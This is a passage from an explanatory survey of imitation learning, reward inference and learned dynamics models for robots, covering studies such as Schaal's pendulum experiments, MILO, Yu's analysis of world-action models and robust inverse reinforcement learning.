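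*Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that one training procedure can serve several of these purposes. The procedure starts with a model of the dynamics and a cost, both with adjustable parameters, and computes the best trajectory under them. It then measures how good that trajectory is for the task and calculates how to adjust each parameter slightly to improve it. If the measure is the distance from a demonstration, the procedure infers the cost and the dynamics together, though errors in the two can cancel out, as in other joint estimates. If the researcher sets the cost to zero, every sequence of actions is equally good, so the procedure can take the recorded actions as given and fit only the dynamics.

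### Which part of a learner benefits from a demonstration

*Learning From Demonstration* (Schaal, 1996) tested whether a demonstration is most useful for giving a learner its initial policy, value function or dynamics model. The learner knew the reward in every case. In one simulated task, a motor had to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it upright. The motor was too weak to hold the pendulum more than about 31° from vertical, so the learner had to pump it back and forth without gaining so much speed that it overshot the top. The demonstrations were five successful swing-ups.

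Schaal first tried a learner that improved its value function only through real trials. When it started with the demonstrator's policy, it pumped the pendulum correctly from the first trial but took as long to master balancing as one starting from scratch. Starting with a model of the pendulum didn't speed up learning, because the value function was much harder to learn than the model. A value function estimated from the demonstrations didn't help either, since five recordings cover only a small part of the possible states.

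The model became useful in another version of the learner, which ran five simulated trials in its current model after each real trial. When the initial model came from the demonstrations, this learner needed only two or three real trials to swing the pendulum up and keep it balanced.

Balancing a pole on a simulated cart is a nearly linear task, and a 30-second demonstration was enough for all the methods. The demonstrator's policy kept the pole upright while the learner improved on that policy. After about two minutes, the learner's policy was almost optimal and responded three to ten times as strongly as the demonstrator's to each kind of deviation.

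Balancing a pole on a real robot arm was harder because camera images arrived 120 milliseconds late, the arm didn't carry out commands exactly, and people who balance a pole rely partly on an internal state that a camera can't record. A policy fitted to a person's movements could easily fail to keep the pole up, so Schaal used the demonstration only to learn how the pole responds to movements of the hand. The robot then balanced the pole after a single trial, compared with 10 to 20 trials without a demonstration. This worked with many different poles and with demonstrations from anyone in the laboratory. People's reliance on an internal state made their policy hard to copy, but it probably made the dynamics easier to identify because their actions didn't follow exactly from the observed state.

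*Robot learning from demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997) describes a robot arm learning the swing-up task. Copying the demonstrated motion was not enough, so the robot learned a reward from the demonstration and a dynamics model from its own repeated attempts. Planning with both led to rapid learning.

These results favour explicit models, but poles and pendulums are unusually easy to model because a few numbers describe their motion. The dynamics of scrambling an egg would be much harder to learn.

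### Copying with a known model

An engineer who already knows the dynamics can use them to rule out bad copies of the expert's policy. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, Barratt and colleagues, 2020) does this for linear systems. It fits a policy to the expert's actions but accepts only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost. The constraint is based on Kalman's question of which controllers are optimal for some cost.

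In the system x′ = 1.2x + u with the control u = −kx, the best gain k lies between 0.37 and 1.2 if both deviations x and pushes u are penalized. It is close to 0.37 when the penalty on deviations is relatively small, and close to 1.2 when the penalty on pushes is relatively small. If the gain estimated from a few noisy demonstrations were 0.1, a clone with that gain would let deviations grow by 10% a step. Requiring the gain to be optimal for some pair of penalties raises it above 0.37, so that deviations shrink by at least 17% a step.

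In larger systems, the policy and the cost it minimizes are difficult to find together, so the algorithm alternates between adjusting the policy with the cost fixed and adjusting the cost with the policy fixed. It runs from six starting points and keeps the policy with the best fit.

Palan and colleagues tested the method on random systems with two state variables and two controls. With few demonstrations, plain fitting often produced an unstable policy, whose long-run cost is infinite, but the constrained method never did. The simulated expert was optimal for a quadratic cost apart from random errors, so the constraint was correct by design. The method was also given the exact dynamics, which are known for few robots. Within those limits, the test shows that knowing the dynamics can make up for scarce demonstrations, even when the expert's actual cost isn't needed.

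### Learning the dynamics from a second set of recordings

When the dynamics are unknown and practising is too dangerous, a learner may still have plenty of recordings of less skilled behaviour. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, learn the dynamics from such recordings and the desired behaviour from a very small number of expert actions. Their method, MILO, works as follows:

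1. Train several neural networks on the large dataset to predict the next state.
2. Give each state and action a penalty equal to the largest disagreement between the networks.
3. Run the current policy in the learned model, and find the cost function that best distinguishes its states and actions from the expert's.
4. Improve the policy under that cost plus the penalty, while also training it to predict the expert's recorded actions. Go back to step 3.

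The penalty keeps the policy away from situations the model knows little about. The large dataset therefore has to cover only what the expert does, not everything a policy might try. For a task of H steps, each costing between 0 and 1, Chang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ the learner's extra cost is at most

8H² × σ + 2H √( ln(2|F| / δ) / 2n )

Here σ bounds the model's average error over the expert's states and actions, n is the number of expert actions and |F| is the number of candidate cost functions. With H = 100, |F| = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the second term is 4.6. The first term is 8 even when σ is 0.0001, so the guarantee requires a very accurate model.

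The experiments used five simulated robots, each with a million recorded steps from a policy that achieved 25–66% of the expert's score. MILO did better than cloning on all five and came close to the expert on three. Chang and colleagues then replaced the large dataset with recordings of a weaker policy and of random actions. The table gives MILO's scores as percentages of the expert's.

| Robot | Original recordings | Weaker policy | Random actions |
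|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 95% | 66% | 42% |
| Two-legged walker | 72% | 27% | 23% |
| Half-cheetah | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| Four-legged ant | 102% | 99% | 21% |
| Humanoid | 88% | 72% | 8% |

The datasets were all the same size, so a million recorded steps are of little use if they miss the situations the expert gets into. The comparison with cloning also needs a caveat, because cloning can succeed on these robots with a single complete run, so Chang and colleagues deliberately used very few expert actions, sampled at random from many runs.

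In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) also learn a penalised model of the dynamics, but use it to infer a reward. They fit the reward with the alternating procedure from their 2022 paper, running the policy inside the learned model. They prove that the model has to be accurate only on the states and actions the expert visits.

The next table compares the reward method with cloning and ValueDICE, a matching method, after 5,000 expert demonstrations. Cloning and ValueDICE used only the expert data, while the reward method learned its dynamics from one of three standard datasets. The first comes from a partly trained policy, the second from that policy's earlier training, and the third from a mixture of the partly trained policy and an expert. Scores are percentages of the expert's score.

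| Robot | Cloning | ValueDICE | Reward method, partly trained policy | Reward method, earlier training | Reward method, mixture with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 80% | 88% | 70% | 87% | 95% |
| Half-cheetah | 37% | 9% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| Two-legged walker | 43% | 59% | 74% | 74% | 78% |

The reward method did much better on the half-cheetah and walker, but with the first dataset it did worse than cloning on the hopper. Its scores rose most when the recordings included expert behaviour, as the theory predicts. Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned with the third dataset to label the second, and trained a policy on the labelled data. This policy scored about as well as one trained on a reward inferred with the second dataset. The reward therefore transferred to different recordings of the same robot, which is an easier test than transferring to a robot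 with different dynamics.

Later work applies similar ideas to robot arms. *World4RL* (2025) trained a model on 50 expert demonstrations, 150 runs of a cloned policy and 30 runs of random actions for each of six simulated tasks. Refining a policy inside the model made it succeed more often than imitation learning did, especially on harder tasks such as pulling a lever. The imitation learners had only the 50 demonstrations, so part of the gain could come from the extra data. But methods that learned from both the demonstrations and the cloned policy's runs, without practising in a model, also did worse than *World4RL*.

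A learner that can practise in the real environment can keep correcting its model. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) combines this approach with a reward based on estimates of how common each state and action is in the expert's data and in the learner's. The method reached expert-level performance on tasks from three standard benchmark collections.

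### Predicting the future before acting

Some robots predict what is about to happen and then choose an action that fits the prediction. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that, in the ideal case, this method has the same target as behavioural cloning, even though it looks like planning.

Suppose an operator moves blocks into a bin, gripping them 70% of the time and pushing them the other 30%. Gripping succeeds 60% of the time and pushing 90%. A robot trained on recordings of the operator learns how often each outcome occurs and which action usually goes with it.

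| Predicted future | How often it occurs | Chance that the operator gripped |
|---|---|---|
| Block lands in the bin | 69% | 61% |
| Block misses the bin | 31% | 90% |

If the robot samples a future from this distribution and then samples an action that goes with it, it grips with probability 0.69 × 0.61 + 0.31 × 0.90 = 0.70. It has reproduced the operator's policy exactly, including the preference for the worse method. In general, summing over every possible future y gives

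Σ P(y | history) P(a | history, y) = P(a | history)

A clone learns the right-hand side directly. The equality requires both systems to receive the same history, learn perfectly from unlimited data of the same kind, and be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. The robot must also sample each future as often as it occurs in the data. If it sampled only futures in which the block lands in the bin, it would grip 61% of the time and succeed 72% of the time, compared with the operator's 69% success rate.

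A planner uses the same data to estimate how often each action would succeed, and gets 60% for gripping and 90% for pushing. It then always pushes and succeeds 90% of the time. Yu points out that both figures can also be calculated from a perfectly trained predict-then-act model's probabilities for futures and actions. To use them, the robot has to fix each candidate action in turn and compare the results.

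The comparison can mislead if the record omits something that affects both the choice and the result, as the pilot's record omitted the gusts. In an extreme example from Yu, a person presses a button whenever a light comes on, which happens half the time, and a door opens after each press. The record omits the light. The button may open the door, or a timer may control both the light and the door. Both explanations would produce identical recordings, but pressing the button every time, whether or not the light came on, would always open the door in the first case and the door would open only half the time in the second.

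The data can also lack an action entirely. In another of Yu's examples, the demonstrator always takes an action worth 1/2, while the alternative is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in another. A clone never tries the alternative and may lose 1/2. A learner that knows the two possible environments, but not which one it is in, can do no better than toss a coin, which limits its average loss to 1/4 in either. If it can try the alternative once, it learns which environment it is in and loses nothing from then on. Inverse Transition Learning assumes that the demonstrator is competent, so it would infer from the demonstrator's choice that the alternative is worse.

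Predicting the future can still help in practice, despite Yu's equivalence. During training, the learner can see the future that followed each action, which often makes the action easier to predict. When the robot runs, it must predict that future itself, and its mistakes can cancel the gain. If errors in predicting futures and actions total at most ε per step, the two kinds of system behave differently over T steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, this bound is 39%, so two imperfect systems may behave quite differently even though their ideal versions are identical.

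### Robots that predict video

The question matters because many recent robot systems predict the future. A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on images and text, then learns to predict a demonstrator's actions. A world-action model usually starts from a network that generates video, then learns to predict both what the robot will see and what it should do. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one, DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters. The survey also reports the argument that a vision-language-action model learns about physics only from robot actions, whereas a video generator has already been trained on footage of many moving objects.

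*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes several ways to combine prediction and action. The most direct is to generate a video of the task and then work out which actions would produce it. Other systems generate video and actions together, or use a video model's internal features without generating a complete video. *SWAM* (2026), for example, trains on both video prediction and demonstrated actions, so that the robot can use what it has learned about movement to choose actions.

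Yu's result applies to any part of such systems' training that teaches them to reproduce demonstrated actions. They may still perform better than clones trained only on the robot demonstrations, because pretraining on video gives them additional data. But a higher success rate alone doesn't show that a robot can compare actions. Yu proposes starting from one state, specifying several actions, and checking the predicted result of each. The experimenter should then test whether choosing between these predictions works better than predicting a future and acting on it.

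*LaLa-World* (2026) describes Cosmos Policy, which predicts actions, future states and values together. A robot could generate several candidate actions and use the predicted values to choose between them. Those values would be reliable only for actions whose effects could be identified from the training data.

### Using a reward under new dynamics

One reason to infer a reward is to use it in a machine that moves differently from the expert. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that knows its own dynamics but not the expert's. The paper assumes that the reward depends only on the state, because the best action for reaching a goal may differ for the learner and the expert.

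Suppose that for the learner, a good action always leads to a state with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad action always leads to one with a reward of −1. The expert's actions are less reliable, so it ends up in the bad state 10% of the time despite always choosing the good action. A standard maximum causal entropy learner tries to match how often the expert visits each state. Because the learner's own actions never fail, it has to choose the bad action 10% of the time, which lowers its expected total discounted reward from 9 to 7.2 when γ = 0.9.

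Viano and colleagues prove that such a mismatch can reduce the learner's total reward by at most

γR_max d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward and d measures the greatest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, a difference of d = 0.01 could cost up to 0.9, out of a possible total of 10.

The proposed remedy adds an opponent during training. At each step, the opponent takes control with a fixed probability and picks the action that hurts the learner most. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the learner and opponent together visit each state as often as the expert did, and then removes the opponent. In the example, an opponent with a 10% chance of control accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can choose the good action every time and the loss disappears.

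In grid worlds where the expert and learner had different amounts of random movement, the standard method did worse as the difference grew, while the robust method stayed closer to the best possible performance. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method was sometimes slightly worse because it guarded against differences that didn't exist. The main plots show the best result from several opponent strengths, but a user would have to choose the strength in advance, perhaps from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

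Economists face a similar problem when a government considers a policy it has never tried. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study of car taxes in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had changed little. A summary of past behaviour could therefore show what Danes buy under high taxes but not what they would buy under much lower ones. Rawat and Rust compare such summaries to imitation learning, and models of people's preferences to inverse reinforcement learning.

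The researchers inferred people's preferences from a model of how they own and trade cars. They then recalculated the whole market under different taxes, because the price of new cars affects what people will pay for used ones. They predicted that Denmark could lower its tax on new cars and raise its tax on petrol in a way that benefits most citizens, increases total revenue from cars and reduces carbon dioxide emissions. This prediction depends on the model of preferences and the market being right. If Denmark had varied its taxes widely in the past, economists might have been able to predict the effects from a summary of how people responded, without some of those assumptions.

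### When copying works better

A planner that uses an explicit dynamics model can exploit the model's errors. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth 10, and its estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan it picks will appear to be worth about 12.5, because it picks the one with the largest positive error. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, calls it model exploitation when a policy finds high rewards that exist only because the model is wrong. Cloning has no predicted reward to exploit, but it can still drift away from the expert's states.

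The penalties used by Chang and Zeng and their colleagues reduce this danger. MILO generally performed worse without its penalty. But a strong penalty can make a learner miss good options, such as the courier's lane through the woods.

A model can also be accurate about details that don't matter for the task. A video model might reproduce the pattern on a tablecloth perfectly but misjudge whether a cup will slip from the gripper. The *World Models* survey notes that low prediction error does not guarantee a model useful for choosing actions. It cites a method that predicts several future steps at once, which improved performance by 44% over models that predict one step at a time.

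Explicit models also require more computation. A clone needs one round of supervised training and then a single calculation for each action. The offline methods also train several dynamics models and repeatedly improve a policy inside them. Generating a full video before each movement takes a lot of computation, which is one reason some world-action systems use only features from the video model. Others predict the future only during training, as an additional task for the policy.

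If the goal and environment will stay the same and there are enough good demonstrations, the extra work of inferring rewards or modelling dynamics may bring very little benefit. Copying also makes sense when nobody can identify the effects of untried actions, because a planner would depend on guesses about those effects, while a cloned policy at least stays close to what the expert has already done.

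Engineers can also combine the approaches. MILO keeps a cloning term in its objective while it plans in a learned model. Atkeson and Schaal gave their robot a component that learned from the robot's attempts without using the model. This helped compensate for errors in the model's structure and for the time the model took to learn.
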